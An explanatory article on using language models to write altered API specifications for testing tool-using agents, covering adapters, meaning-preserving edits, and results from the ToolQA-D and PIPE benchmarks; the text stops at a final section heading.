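# Using language models to write altered API specifications for testing the robustness of agents

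## What an API specification tells an agent, and how it can change without changing meaning

A tool-using agent is a language model connected to ordinary software that lets it take actions such as looking up a price, sending a message or changing a booking. The model produces only text, so it uses the software by writing requests in a fixed form, which a surrounding program carries out. Developers give the model a written description of the requests it can make, similar to the API documentation that programmers read (an API, or application programming interface, is the set of requests that a program accepts from other programs). These descriptions change as products change. A robustness test checks whether an agent that completes its tasks with one description still completes them with another that describes the same functions under different names or in a different layout. Since 2024, several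 research groups have used a language model to write the altered descriptions.

### How a call reaches the software and comes back

The text an agent reads about a tool is its *tool specification*. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of a standard for connecting models to outside programs, lists the main parts: a unique name, a description in plain language, a schema for the parameters and, optionally, a schema for the response. A schema states which fields exist, what type each has and which ones a caller must fill in. An invented weather tool, written here in a simplified notation, will serve as the example:

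```
name:         get_weather
description:  Return the forecast for a city on a given date.
parameters:   city  (text)    city and country, e.g. "Paris, France"
              date  (text)    YYYY-MM-DD
response:     temperature  (number)  degrees Celsius
              conditions   (text)
```

Suppose a user asks what to wear in Paris on 14 June. The application sends the model the question together with this specification. The model replies with a structured call that names `get_weather` and gives values for `city` and `date`. The application passes the call to the *back end*, the program that fetches the forecast, and sends the result to the model in a second request. The model then writes its answer or makes another call. OpenAI's *Function calling* guide describes the same steps.

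The model never sees the back end. OpenAI inserts the tool definitions into the system message, the standing instructions at the start of the model's input, so changing a specification changes the prompt. Wording can also affect whether the model calls a tool at all. According to Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude*, the model decides when to call a tool based on the user's request and the tool's description.

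### Three rewrites and their adapters

Because the specification is separate from the back end, a tester can rewrite the specification without changing the back end, provided that an *adapter* translates between them. An adapter is code that turns a call written for the altered specification (the *variant*) into a call the original back end accepts, and translates the response back where needed. The table shows three variants of the weather tool, all with the same back end.

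| Variant | What the agent writes | What the adapter does | What the agent gets back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | `get_weather(city="Paris, France", date="2027-06-14")` | Nothing | `{"temperature": 18, "conditions": "cloudy"}` |
| Renamed | `fetch_forecast(place="Paris, France", day="2027-06-14")` | Replaces the three new names with the old ones | `{"temperature": 18, "conditions": "cloudy"}` |
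| Reparameterised | `get_weather(city="Paris", country="France", date="2027-06-14")` | Joins city and country into one string, with a comma between them | `{"temperature": 18, "conditions": "cloudy"}` |
| Reformatted | `get_weather(city="Paris, France", date="2027-06-14")` | Leaves the call alone and wraps the response in a new object | `{"forecast": {"temperature": 18, "conditions": "cloudy"}}` |

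Changes of this sort happen in working products. Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy (2026), in *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift*, checked 11 entries from the official changelogs of Notion and Stripe. Six matched edits to documentation or parameters, three involved adding or consolidating neighbouring tools or endpoints, and two were restructurings too large to count as surface changes. Eleven entries from two companies can't establish how often such changes occur.

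A variant is *meaning-preserving* if every task that can be solved through the original specification can also be solved through the variant, with the same final state. For a booking tool, the final state is the contents of the booking database when the agent stops. For a tool that only looks things up, it is the information the agent has at that point. *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tests this by rewriting the correct calls for the variant, running them through the adapter, and accepting the variant only if the adapter outputs the original actions. The agent's transcript can differ from the original one, because an agent that corrects a call the tool rejected still executes the same action.

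A variant that splits `country` out of `city` can easily fail this test. Suppose the original back end also accepted "Paris" alone and picked the most likely country. If the variant made `country` required, the agent would need information the user may never have given, and some tasks would no longer work as before. The tester would have to make `country` optional and have the adapter pass on "Paris" alone.

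An adapter guarantees that a correct call exists, but not that an agent could work it out from the specification. The adapter would still work if the tool were renamed `x7` and its description deleted. This is why Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, kept a detailed description of each action when they replaced its name with a meaningless symbol. Even with the description, a variant can be harder to read than the original, so a lower score on it does not necessarily mean that the agent had memorised the old wording.

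### A small change that alters the answer

Now suppose that the weather tool begins to return Fahrenheit. The response for Paris contains 64.4 where it used to contain 18. No adapter converts the number, and the specification still reads "degrees Celsius". The call succeeds, and a schema check passes because 64.4 is a valid number. But an agent asked to warn the user if the temperature goes above 30 degrees will now send a warning on a mild day. An adapter could restore the meaning by converting 64.4 back to 18, or the specification could state the new unit so that the agent can do the conversion itself.

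A rewrite can easily lose a unit because specifications put units in different places. In OpenAI's weather example, the unit is a parameter with two permitted values. The Model Context Protocol puts it in a note in the response schema ("Temperature in celsius"), and that schema is optional. In Anthropic's example, it appears only in the returned text. Someone converting a tool from one of these layouts to another can drop the unit, and the change will look like reformatting.

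### Equivalence and corruption

Some tests damage the specification on purpose to see how an agent copes with bad documentation, which is a different question from how it handles changes that preserve meaning. *Butterfly Effects in Toolchains* (Xiong, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used both kinds of edit to study how models fill in parameters. Applied to the weather tool, its swapped-description edit would attach the explanation of `city` to `date` and the explanation of `date` to `city`. Its wrong-type edit might declare `date` a whole number. Both are *corruption*, because the text now gives the agent false information about the back end. The study also reordered the parameter descriptions and changed the field names in responses to camel case (`windSpeed` in place of `wind_speed`). These edits leave everything an agent needs in place.

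A tester has to judge whether a variant is faithful by comparing its text with what the back end and adapter really do. A small drop in performance does not show that the variant was faithful, and a large one does not show that it was corrupt. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, Xiong and colleagues found that parameter values strayed from the task in 46.0% of cases when types were wrong and in 27.8% when descriptions were borrowed from unrelated tools. When descriptions were swapped, the figure was 21.5%, hardly more than the 20.7% for a harmless change of order. A likely reason is that names such as `city` and `date` convey most of the meaning, so the model can ignore a false description beside them.

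Whether an altered specification keeps its original meaning affects how to interpret a failure. If the specification wrongly asks for a whole number and the agent sends one, the fault lies in the specification. A meaning-preserving variant still describes the correct call, so the failure lies with the agent, or at least with its ability to read that particular wording.

The same edit to a specification can preserve its meaning or change it. Renaming `get_weather` to `fetch_forecast` produces an equivalent specification if an adapter maps the new name to the original function. Without the adapter, the agent reads about a tool that does not exist. *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes "incorrect" tool edits, some of which put a plausible new function name in the text without changing the program behind it.

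### Current and outdated documentation

A tester who has a valid variant must still choose which specification to show the agent. With *current documentation*, the agent reads the variant that the back end accepts. Gu and colleagues use this approach, putting the rewritten interface in the prompt and keeping the tasks and the tools' behaviour fixed. If the specification names a tool `fetch_forecast`, the agent only has to use that name in its call. If it writes `get_weather` anyway, it is following a habit from training instead of the specification.

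With *outdated documentation*, the agent reads the original specification while the back end accepts only the variant. *Learning Evolving Tools for Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) builds its test on this mismatch. The agent's first call to a renamed tool will fail however carefully it reads, so it must learn from the error. In this test, a correct call to a retired tool returns a message that the tool is deprecated and gives the replacement's name, the new parameter and a sample value. For the weather tool, the message would be roughly "`get_weather` is deprecated, use `fetch_forecast` with `place` and `day`." The agent has to notice the message, retry in the new form, and remember that form for later calls.

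So the two set-ups measure different abilities, reading a specification and recovering from errors, and an agent may have one without the other. Scores under outdated documentation also depend heavily on how helpful the error message is. A message that spells out the replacement gives the agent part of the new specification after one failed call. Real systems can give much less detail. The Model Context Protocol classes a call to an unknown tool as a protocol error, a kind that models are less likely to be able to fix, and lets the application choose not to show the model such errors. A changed response format may produce no error, since the call still works and returns data in an unfamiliar format.

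Which set-up is more realistic depends on how the agent gets its specifications. Under the protocol, a server can notify subscribed applications when its list of tools changes, and an application that fetches the list again will have current documentation. If a developer pasted the specification into the agent's prompt before the change, the agent will still have the old version.

### Measuring the difference

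Both set-ups use a paired comparison, in which the same agent attempts the same tasks with the original specification and with the variant, and the same grader scores both. If the tasks differed, a lower score might only mean that the second batch was harder. The *drop* is the score on the original minus the score on the variant. It is a net figure, so newly solved tasks offset newly failed ones.

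A drop of eight points means more for a weak agent than for a strong one. Xu and colleagues therefore report a *relative drop*,

relative drop = 100(C − P)/C,

where C is the clean score, on the unaltered tasks, and P is the score after the change. On Toolathlon, a set of long tool-use tasks across realistic software applications, DeepSeek-V4-Pro fell from 32.0 to 24.1 and Hunyuan-3-High from 16.0 to 8.3. The drops are almost equal, at 7.9 and 7.7 points. The relative drops are 24.7% and 48.1%: one model lost a quarter of its successes and the other lost nearly half. (These figures cover damage to user requests and other inputs as well as to tools, and they illustrate the arithmetic rather than the effect of rewriting a specification.)

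Dividing by the clean score makes the result unstable when C is small. Xu and colleagues used 25 Toolathlon tasks, so a clean score of 16.0 corresponds to four of them. One more clean success, with P unchanged, would have raised Hunyuan's relative drop from 48.1% to 58.5%. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *PPTC-R benchmark*, used a similar rate but declined to rank models by it, because several open models had low rates but scored so poorly that the comparison was useless. It seems safest to report C and P alongside any percentage.

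### Why testers turn to a language model

A program can reliably wrap a response in a new object or add a prefix to every name. It cannot easily reword a tool's specification as a different developer might have written it, with a new name, a new description and parameters that fit together. People can, but slowly, and a benchmark may contain hundreds of tools. A language model does it in seconds. Freshly generated test material also cannot have been in the training data of the model under test, as Zhang and colleagues point out.

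PPTC-R, a benchmark of PowerPoint tasks from March 2024, was an early test of API change. GPT-4 altered only the users' instructions, paraphrasing them and adding small talk, and three of the researchers checked the results. The researchers changed the API themselves, either by adding 97 functions that no task needed or by cutting the list from 49 functions to 24, and they renamed nothing. The longer list is meaning-preserving by the definition above, because every old solution still works. The shorter list is not, and the researchers had to change the expected results to match it. On single steps of slide creation, the 97 extra functions did not affect GPT-4 (75.1% before, 75.7% after), but ChatGPT fell from 70.6% to 55.4%. In the same year, Chen and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite the API text itself.

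## ToolQA-D: GPT-4 rewrites eleven tools while the agent reads outdated documentation

Chen and colleagues released ToolQA-D in October 2024, in a paper that also introduces ToolEVO, a method for training agents to cope with changing tools. The benchmark has 1,430 test questions and three versions of one toolkit: the original and two altered copies, for which GPT-4 wrote new names. The agent always reads the original tools' documentation, which is outdated whenever the server runs an altered copy.

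The models in the paper date from 2024 or earlier, several generations behind current ones, so the scores are only of historical interest. The prompt and the altered tools are still worth studying because the paper prints both, and readers can compare what the researchers asked for with what GPT-4 produced.

### Why the researchers chose ToolQA

ToolQA, a 2023 benchmark by Yuchen Zhuang and colleagues, consists of questions that a model cannot answer from memory alone, such as what percentage the price of coffee changed by on 8 March 2012. The answers are in seven datasets: coffee prices, flights, Airbnb listings, Yelp listings, a personal calendar called Agenda, a network of papers and authors from DBLP, and the text of machine-learning papers from SciREX. The agent has twelve tools for loading and filtering databases, looking things up in the network, searching text, running Python or SQL,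 and submitting the answer. Chen and colleagues altered eleven of them, all except `Finish`, which only submits the answer.

The researchers needed tools they could edit. Many benchmarks of the time used live services from RapidAPI, a marketplace for APIs, and a tester can't rename a function on another company's server, though an adapter in front of the service could simulate simple changes. With ToolQA, the researchers could change the services directly. The toolkit was also small enough to alter completely, which would have been hard with a benchmark of thousands of tools.

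ToolQA was also attractive because it scores only the final answer. Many tool benchmarks instead compare the agent's calls with gold calls, the calls that an answer key records as correct. If `LoadDB` is renamed, every gold call that contains it is wrong until someone rewrites the key. A ToolQA answer, such as the −0.18% change in the coffee price, stays correct whatever the tools are called. However, the score can't be used to tell which tools an agent mastered. ToolQA's SQL tool can fetch some of the same data as its filtering tool, so an agent that never learned to use the new filter might still answer correctly.

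### The instructions GPT-4 received

Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4 a list of tool and parameter names, some examples and six instructions. GPT-4 had to keep the meaning of every name and write the names in camelCase, which joins words and capitalizes each new one, as in `getValue`. It also had to insert special characters such as an underscore, @, % or # at random between words, but never inside a word, because the researchers wanted the model under test to still process the words normally. For example, `Fetch_Agenda_Data` was acceptable, but `Fe_tchAgen_daData` was not.

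GPT-4 could replace words with synonyms or related terms, and add or drop words, as long as the overall meaning stayed the same. The new names had to follow common programming practice, be logical and intuitive to a developer, and be unique. Without the uniqueness requirement, `NodeCheck` and `EdgeCheck` could both become `ValidateGraph`, and a call would no longer identify one tool.

Some of these instructions conflict. A name with underscores is no longer camelCase, and most programming languages don't allow a percent sign in a function name. In a sample of its output, GPT-4 resolved the conflict differently from one name to the next. Chen and colleagues trained their own agent on one altered set, here called the *training variants*, and kept the *held-out variants* for testing.

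| Original | Training variant | Held-out variant |
|---|---|---|
| `LoadDB(DBName)` | `InitializeDatabase(DatabaseName)` | `Init_DB(DatabaseName)` |
| `FilterDB(condition)` | `Apply_Database_Filters(condition1, condition2)` | `DoFilter_OnDatabase(filterCriteria1, filterCriteria2)` |
| `NeighbourCheck(GraphName, Node)` | `Verify_NeighbourNodes(Graph_Name, graphNode, ReturnResult)` | `Get_NeighbourList(Graph, Vertex, ReturnValue)` |
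| `NodeCheck(GraphName, Node)` | `ValidateGraphNode(Graph_Name, graphNode)` | `Inspect_TheNodes(Graph, Vertex)` |
| `EdgeCheck(GraphName, Node1, Node2)` | `ValidateGraphEdge(Graph_Name, NodeInfos)` | `Inspect_TheEdges(CheckInfos)` |
| `PythonInterpreter(Python)` | `Execute_Python_Script(PythonCode)` | `Process_Python_Code(python_execute_Code)` |

GPT-4 was instructed to preserve the meaning of each tool's name, which can be a poor guide to what the tool does. `NodeCheck` returns the details of a point in the network, such as an author or a paper. "Validate" is a fair synonym for "check", but `ValidateGraphNode` sounds like a tool that reports whether a point is valid. `Verify_NeighbourNodes` has the same problem, since the tool only lists neighbours. In the held-out set, GPT-4 happened to choose `Get_NeighbourList`, which describes the function better than the original name. A generator that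 worked from each tool's full description would probably have made fewer of these mistakes.

### The changes that went beyond names

The prompt covers only the names of tools and parameters. Elsewhere in the paper, Chen and colleagues describe further changes that they say slightly alter what the tools do and how an agent calls them. Each of these changes needs its own check against the definition of a meaning-preserving variant.

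An adapter could easily handle the change to `FilterDB`. The original took all its conditions in one string, such as "NAME=Chao Zhang, Date<=2004-01-16". The altered versions take each condition as a separate parameter, which an adapter could join with commas. The original `EdgeCheck` took its two points separately, but the altered versions pack them into one string, each in square brackets after a label. An adapter would have to unpack that string, which works for ordinary names but could fail if a paper title contains square brackets.

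Several altered tools also have new input requirements. The Python tool in the training set rejects any code that does not begin with the phrase "The Python code is as follows:", and the SQL tool has a similar rule. The held-out versions require different phrases. The tools can still do everything they did before, since an agent can put the phrase in front of any program and the server can strip it off. But no agent could guess the rule from the name `PythonCode`, and a company would be unlikely to introduce one like it. Chen and colleagues wanted to stop agents from rigidly copying the calls in their documentation. An arbitrary rule works well for that purpose, but it is a weaker guide to how agents would handle an ordinary product update.

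The calendar search changed more. `RetrieveAgenda` became `Fetch_Agenda_Data` and gained a parameter, `return_num`, that sets how many results come back. Conference slides by Chen and colleagues show a search for Amelia's breakfast meeting on 16 January 2022. The original tool returned one passage, about a lunch in September. The altered tool, set to return three, returned the same lunch, the breakfast meeting and another lunch. The variant meets the definition, but it can also find answers that the original missed with the same query. The drop in accuracy therefore reflects both the difficulty of learning a new call and the benefit of a better search. This may help to explain why the score of one fine-tuned model, described below, fell least on calendar questions. It dropped from 68% to 58% on the held-out variants, while the model's score on coffee questions dropped from 100% to 11%.

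### Names that real interfaces reject

The altered tools in the main test contain no special character except the underscore. In a separate test of names, GPT-4 used a wider range of special characters and produced `Load@DB`, `Get@Value`, `Load#Graph`, `Edge#Check` and `Node%Check`. According to Anthropic's *Define tools*, a tool name may contain only letters, digits, underscores and hyphens, up to 128 characters. In the OpenAI forum thread *Clarifying tool name rules for MCP and OpenAI APIs*, the developer who started it found that OpenAI's validation rule permits the same characters. Another user there reported that the API had refused a 66-character name because the limit was 64.

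Both providers would therefore reject five of the eleven names in that test. The test ran anyway because a ToolQA-D agent writes its calls as plain text, with one line for the tool and another for its input, and no provider's interface checks them. Chen and colleagues report that special characters posed "significant challenges" even when the words stayed the same, but that finding is based partly on names an agent would never meet through these interfaces. A tester who wants realistic variants can check the generated names against the provider's naming rule.

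### An error message that contains the answer

The coffee question shows what happens when an agent uses an outdated call. The agent had found an opening price of 189.7 and a closing price of 189.35, and called `PythonInterpreter` to calculate the percentage change. The server replied that this tool was deprecated and that its replacement was `Execute_Python_Script`, with the parameter `PythonCode`. It also gave a sample value that began with the required phrase. The agent copied the phrase, added its own formula after it and got −0.18. It then called `UpdateTool`, an extra tool that adds a description of the new tool to the prompt, so it would not have to rediscover the call later.

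A good score on ToolQA-D is therefore no evidence that an agent could work out a changed interface with less help.

The server gives this help only when the call would have been correct under the old documentation. If the agent writes `LoadDBName` where the documentation has `DBName`, the server returns only a message that there was "some error in content" and an instruction to try again. An agent can easily get this vaguer message after a deprecation error, when it tries the new tool and gets a detail wrong.

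Ray and Goyal (2026), in *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop*, measured how much a list of valid alternatives helps in a different setting, 50 small text-adventure games. A model wrote a plan of up to four commands, a program rejected any plan that contained an impossible command, and the model had up to four attempts. With a bare rejection, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B won 14 games and Llama-3.1-8B won 8. When the message also gave the failed command and the commands possible at that point, they won 36 and 29. With details of the failure but no alternatives, they won only 18 and 9. A deprecation error that names the replacement provides the kind of information that helped most in these games, and it leaves the agent only one option to consider.

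A tester could make the message much less helpful. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), Obada Kraishan simulated a renamed parameter by rejecting a call with an unknown-argument error. That fault occurs only once, so an agent can recover by sending the same call again, whereas in ToolQA-D the old call never works again. Combining Kraishan's terse message with ToolQA-D's permanent change would make a harder test than either.

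*Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) tested 13 open models and found that the same error message leads to different next actions depending on where it appears in the conversation. The paper also describes a system that restates a failure in a new user turn and adds a sentence of guidance. On ToolMaze, a benchmark of tool failures, this raised success on explicit errors by 14.2 points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. ToolQA-D puts its errors where the tool's result would normally go, and other placements might well have produced different scores.

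The prompt also helps the agent. Chen and colleagues write that they deliberately gave the agent no indication that a tool might be deprecated. Yet the prompt in their appendix includes a guideline to record a new tool with `UpdateTool` after discovering that the old one is deprecated and successfully calling its replacement. All the models received the same prompt, so the comparison between them is still fair, but an agent without the guideline might have done worse.

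### Scores from 2024

In ToolEVO, a model practises on the training variants with only the original documentation in its prompt. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, which tries many possible next steps and explores the promising ones further. Chen and colleagues then fine-tune the model on its own successful attempts, which include the errors it met and how it recovered from them.

For comparison, they fine-tuned a second copy of each model on successful attempts from a server that ran the original tools, so the documentation was always right. They call this Static-SFT, and its results are labeled "static" in the table. The figures are the average percentage of easy questions answered correctly.

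| Model | Original tools | Training variants | Held-out variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, static | 70.2 | 37.2 | 20.4 |
| Llama3-8B, ToolEVO | 66.7 | 66.2 | 61.6 |
| Llama3-8B, no extra training | 35.5 | 31.5 | 10.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.2 | 63.5 | 60.2 |

The static model had the best score on the original tools but lost 49.8 points, or 71% of its successes, on the held-out variants. The ToolEVO model lost 5.1 points. Both started from the same Llama3-8B and used the same prompt, so the difference comes from their training. Training with reliable documentation improved the model's use of that documentation but made it much less able to depart from it.

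Claude 3.5 Sonnet did almost as well as the ToolEVO model on the held-out variants without any special training. Its small losses depend on the questions being easy, however. On the hard ones, which need longer chains of calls, it fell from 45.3 on the original tools to 35.0 on the training variants and 32.1 on the held-out ones. The ToolEVO model started much lower on these questions, at 30.3, but kept 28.3 on the held-out variants. (GPT-4, which wrote the names, was also among the models tested.)

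Only the ToolEVO model practised on the training variants. For every other model, the two altered toolkits are two samples of GPT-4's work, and their effects can differ widely. Llama3-8B without extra training lost 4.0 points on one and 24.8 on the other. Qwen2-7B, a model of similar size, scored 48.2 on the original tools and lost 6.7 and 5.8. A tester who generated only one set could have reported either that Llama3-8B was fairly robust or that it collapsed. Generating several sets and reporting the spread would be safer.

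The ToolEVO model's held-out score of 61.6 shows that it could cope with new names and wording for kinds of change it had already practised, but not how it would handle a new kind, such as one tool split into two. Chen and colleagues say that its training data contain no API information from the held-out variants. But the training and held-out variants both call the database parameter `DatabaseName`, and they share most of their structural changes: both split the filter conditions, pack the two points of `EdgeCheck` into a string and require a phrase before code.

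The averages also hide large differences between the collections. With the training variants, the static model's score fell from 100% to 14% on coffee questions but only from 88% to 86% on Yelp questions, although both depend on database tools. On the easy SciREX questions, no model scored above 4% with any toolkit. These scores had little room to fall and make up one seventh of the average, so every average drop is somewhat smaller than the drop on questions the models could answer.

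Chen and colleagues removed parts of ToolEVO to see which ones mattered. Without `UpdateTool`, the Llama3-8B version scored 55.4 on the held-out variants, down from 61.6. When they kept the model's reflection on deprecation errors but removed its reflection on ordinary call errors, the score fell to 41.7. So besides reading the helpful message, the model had to correct its own mistakes with the new tools, often with only the vague error to go on.

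### Names, parameters and responses tested separately

The main test changes tool names, parameters and response formats all at once. To separate the effects, Chen and colleagues had GPT-4 produce new variants that each changed only one of these, and ran four Llama 3 models on them: the 70B model, the untrained 8B model, and the static and ToolEVO versions of the 8B model. The name changes, which included `RetrieveAgenda` to `FetchAgenda` and `LoadDB` to `LoadDatabase`, were milder than most in the main test. The parameter changes included `keyword` to `SearchQuery` and `DBName` to `TheDBName`. For the response changes, the server wrapped the usual text in an object with two fields, `State` and `Message`.

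Parameter changes did the most harm, followed by name changes and then response changes. The paper presents these results as bar charts without exact values, so the order is clearer than the size of the gaps. Chen and colleagues suggest that a model may overlook a small parameter change when the tool's name stays the same. This seems plausible with outdated documentation, where the old and new calls look nearly identical and the agent has to spot the difference in an error message. With current documentation, the agent would only have to copy the parameter name from it, and the order might not hold.

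The parameters listed as original in the parameter test include `return_num`, `ReturnResult` and `NodeInfos`, which come from the training variants and do not occur in the original tools. The test may therefore have started from a mixture of toolkits, which would make it harder to compare with the test of names.

Changed responses had little effect, apart from a modest decline on the hard questions. Chen and colleagues argue that this is because calling a tool correctly is harder than reading what it returns. The change was also very small, since the response kept all the original text under the label `Message` and the call itself still worked. The result supports the claim that agents can read a response wrapped in a new label, but it does not show what happens when a response renames its fields, moves a value several levels down or switches units.

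### Which mistakes the agents made

Chen and colleagues sampled 50 failures from each of four models in the runs with held-out variants and sorted them by cause. In 78% of the static model's failures, it called a deprecated tool, received a message naming the new one, and called the old tool again. This error accounted for 6% of failures for the 70B Llama model and GPT-4o-mini, and 2% for the ToolEVO model. In 68% of its failures, the 70B model switched to the replacement tool but called it incorrectly. The ToolEVO model called the new tools successfully in 68% of its failures, but then missed information in a response or reached a wrong answer.

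These are shares of failures, and the models failed at very different rates. On the easy questions with held-out variants, the static model got 79.6% wrong and the ToolEVO model 38.4%.

A model can become more likely to make a call after that call has failed. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, studied six small models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. When the models chose among four candidate calls, the probability of choosing the failed one rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after it. Most of the increase came from having the call's text in the conversation, which the models tended to copy. An agent in ToolQA-D has plenty of such text to copy, since the old calls appear in the documentation and in three worked examples before it adds its own failed attempt.

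Copying can't be the whole explanation, because the 70B and ToolEVO models were given the same documentation and examples and rarely got stuck. Gumaan also found that the effect weakens as models grow, and the static model is several times larger than any in that study. The static model's fine-tuning is the likelier cause. It had been trained on tens of thousands of successful attempts in which the documented call was always right, and a single error message was not enough to change its behaviour. To find out whether it would also have ignored correct documentation, a tester would have to change the names in the documentation itself, as Gu and colleagues did.

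## PIPE: replacing action names to detect memorised interfaces

Developers often train an agent by fine-tuning a smaller model to imitate the calls in a stronger model's recorded task runs. The smaller model usually then scores higher on the same benchmark. But it saw the same action names in every run, so the score does not show whether it learned what the actions do or only which names to write. In February 2026, Gu and colleagues proposed PIPE (Perturb Interface Protocol for Evaluation) to distinguish the two. Unlike ToolQA-D, which uses outdated documentation, PIPE can show whether such training does harm even when the agent reads current documentation.

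### How the renaming works

PIPE produces two variants of each environment. One replaces every action name with a synonym, such as `find` for `search` in an online shop, and the other replaces every name with a meaningless symbol, such as `z1`. The adapter rejects any call that uses an old name, so the agent cannot rely on memorised names. In the published examples, the error message includes the correct name, so an agent that calls `click` is told to use `press`.

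Gu and colleagues intended to keep the description of each action intact, but this is difficult when a description contains the action's name. TextCraft, a game based on Minecraft recipes, has actions called `get`, `inventory` and `craft`. In the symbol variant, the explanation that a player can get an object from the inventory became "z1 an object (ingredients) from the z2 or the environment", so part of the description was lost along with the names. GPT-5-mini scored 95 with the original names and 94 with symbols, but Gemma3-4B, without any extra training, fell from 42 to 24. A tester can avoid this loss by replacing a word only where it serves as a name.

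The amount of renaming also varies. ALFWorld, a simulated household, appears in both benchmarks that Gu and colleagues used. In the AgentGym version, they renamed 13 actions, including `go to` and `take`. In the AgentBench version, they changed only the labels that the agent writes before its reasoning and its move, from `THOUGHT` and `ACTION` to `THINK` and `MOVE`. That version therefore tests a change in output format rather than in action names.

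### Hand-made names as a standard

Gu and colleagues report that they designed PIPE's replacement names themselves, so PIPE does not test names generated by a language model. They describe no use of one, though they do not say who proposed each candidate. Several reviewers familiar with tool-using agents then examined the synonyms independently. They kept a synonym only if they agreed that it expressed the same action, made the task neither easier nor harder, and fitted the other names in the environment. The symbols mostly follow a fixed order and needed no such judgement.

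The same criteria could be used to review generated names. A reviewer using them would probably have rejected ToolQA-D's `ValidateGraphNode`, the new name for a tool that returns a node's details. Human reviewers can also approve poor matches. In SciWorld, a simulated science laboratory, they approved `rinse` as a synonym for `flush`, although people flush a toilet and rinse a cup.

### What happened to the scores

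Gu and colleagues define the gap between scores in two ways. Their general formula subtracts the renamed score from the original, while their results tables do the reverse, so the same loss is positive in one place and negative in the other. Here a positive number always means a drop:

average drop = s₀ − (s₁ + s₂)/2

where s₀ is the score with the original names, s₁ with synonyms and s₂ with symbols.

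The study covers 16 environments, including household tasks, online shopping, databases and word games. Six come from AgentBench and ten from AgentGym. For AgentBench, the researchers tested existing models, including AgentLM, a family of Llama 2 models fine-tuned on runs recorded in AgentBench. For AgentGym, they fine-tuned four Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models and tested each before and after. All of these models are small or old by the standards of late 2026.

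| AgentBench environment | Model | Original | Synonyms | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | AgentLM-14B | 61.2 | 4.44 | 3.08 |
| WebShop | GPT-3.5 | 46.0 | 56.4 | 50.5 |
| WebShop | GPT-5-mini | 36.2 | 34.2 | 1.25 |
| Database | AgentLM-14B | 38.0 | 38.3 | 38.3 |
| Database | AgentLM-70B | 42.0 | 2.0 | 13.3 |

WebShop is a simulated online shop with only two actions, `search` and `click`. Renaming them to `query` and `select` eliminated almost all of AgentLM-14B's score. The model scored 61.2 on the original version and 4.44 and 3.08 on the two variants, an average drop of 57.4 points.

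On the Database tasks, the 70B model's performance collapsed while the 14B model's was unaffected. Both learned from the same collection of runs, so the training data alone do not determine how much a model depends on action names. Gu and colleagues show one failure in which an agent had to find how many medals the United States had won. It never queried the table, but answered with the column heading "Total" and then invented further questions and answers.

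Agent-FLAN, another Llama 2 model trained on AgentBench runs, had scores that often fell less than AgentLM's, but its WebShop score still fell from 46.1 to 13.6 and 0. Its developers had tried to separate learning a format from learning to reason, though Gu and colleagues do not claim that this training method caused its better results on other tasks.

### Untrained models as a control

New names might make a task harder for any model. Gu and colleagues checked this with models that had not received the training on recorded runs, which they call untrained. If those models keep their scores and the trained ones do not, added difficulty is an unlikely explanation. The AgentGym experiments provide the better control because they compare the same model before and after training. These are the scores of Qwen3-8B:

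| AgentGym environment | Training on recorded runs | Original | Synonyms | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Before | 46.0 | 47.0 | 52.0 |
| ALFWorld | After | 51.0 | 36.5 | 37.5 |
| SciWorld | Before | 60.1 | 55.3 | 50.8 |
| SciWorld | After | 86.2 | 67.1 | 59.5 |
| WebShop | Before | 10.8 | 13.3 | 14.6 |
| WebShop | After | 86.4 | 80.4 | 84.7 |

In ALFWorld, training raised the score by 5 points with the original action names but lowered it by 10.5 with synonyms and 14.5 with symbols. A developer who looked only at the original benchmark would have seen an improvement. In WebShop, most of a very large gain remained after the renaming. SciWorld lies between them. The trained model's score dropped by an average of 22.9 points there, but the untrained model's also dropped by 7.0, so about 15.8 points of the drop can be attributed to training.

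The control fails for the symbol variant of AgentBench's WebShop. GPT-5-mini, which had not been through this training, lost only 2 points with synonyms but fell from 36.2 to 1.25 with symbols. AgentLM-14B's score of 3.08 with symbols is therefore weak evidence that it had memorised the names. Its score of 4.44 with synonyms is much stronger evidence, because GPT-5-mini handled the same synonyms well. Averaging the two variants gives GPT-5-mini a drop of 18.5 points, which is far from both results, so it seems better to report them separately.

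GPT-3.5 improved with both variants, so a set of names can be hard for one model and easy for another. The AgentBench results also don't include a Llama 2 model without the training, and the GPT models differ from AgentLM in much more than training.

A control with a low score is not very informative, because its score cannot fall far. Before training, Gemma3-4B scored only 7.5 in AgentGym's ALFWorld, so its average drop of 1.5 points is weak evidence of how hard the new names were. Renaming can also make a task easier. GPT-4o-mini scored 0 on Mind2Web, a set of web-browsing tasks, with the original names and 16.5 with synonyms. Four AgentGym environments also have only 20 or 25 test tasks, so a single task can change the score by 4 or 5 points.

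### Calls to names that no longer work

Gu and colleagues also counted how often agents called an action by its old name. When synonyms replaced the action names in SciWorld, Gemma3-4B used old names 0.15 times per task before training and 13.2 times after. For Qwen3-8B, the count rose from 0.01 to 3.7. These counts are more direct evidence than the scores alone that using old names lowered the scores. The agents kept making this mistake even though the error messages gave the replacement names.

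A model that has not trained on a benchmark may still have learned some of its conventions elsewhere. In the two altered variants of SQLGym, the agent has to put its database query in a block marked `query` or `z` instead of the original `sql`. Programmers commonly use the `sql` label, and Gemma3-4B used it 6.9 times per task before any training on recorded runs. GPT-4o-mini used it about once per task in both variants, although its score hardly changed.

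The effect of training varied widely between environments. Gu and colleagues suggest that a model learns what actions do when there are few actions and many recorded runs, and otherwise relies on their names. AgentGym's WebShop (two actions, 3,930 runs) fits this account, as does SciWorld (26 actions, 2,120 runs). The Weather environment fits less well. It has 19 actions and only 311 runs, yet Qwen3-8B scored 40 with the original names, 45 with synonyms and 40 with symbols. Gu and colleagues did not vary the number of actions or runs while holding the rest fixed, so their explanation remains a hypothesis.

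### Interface Reliance

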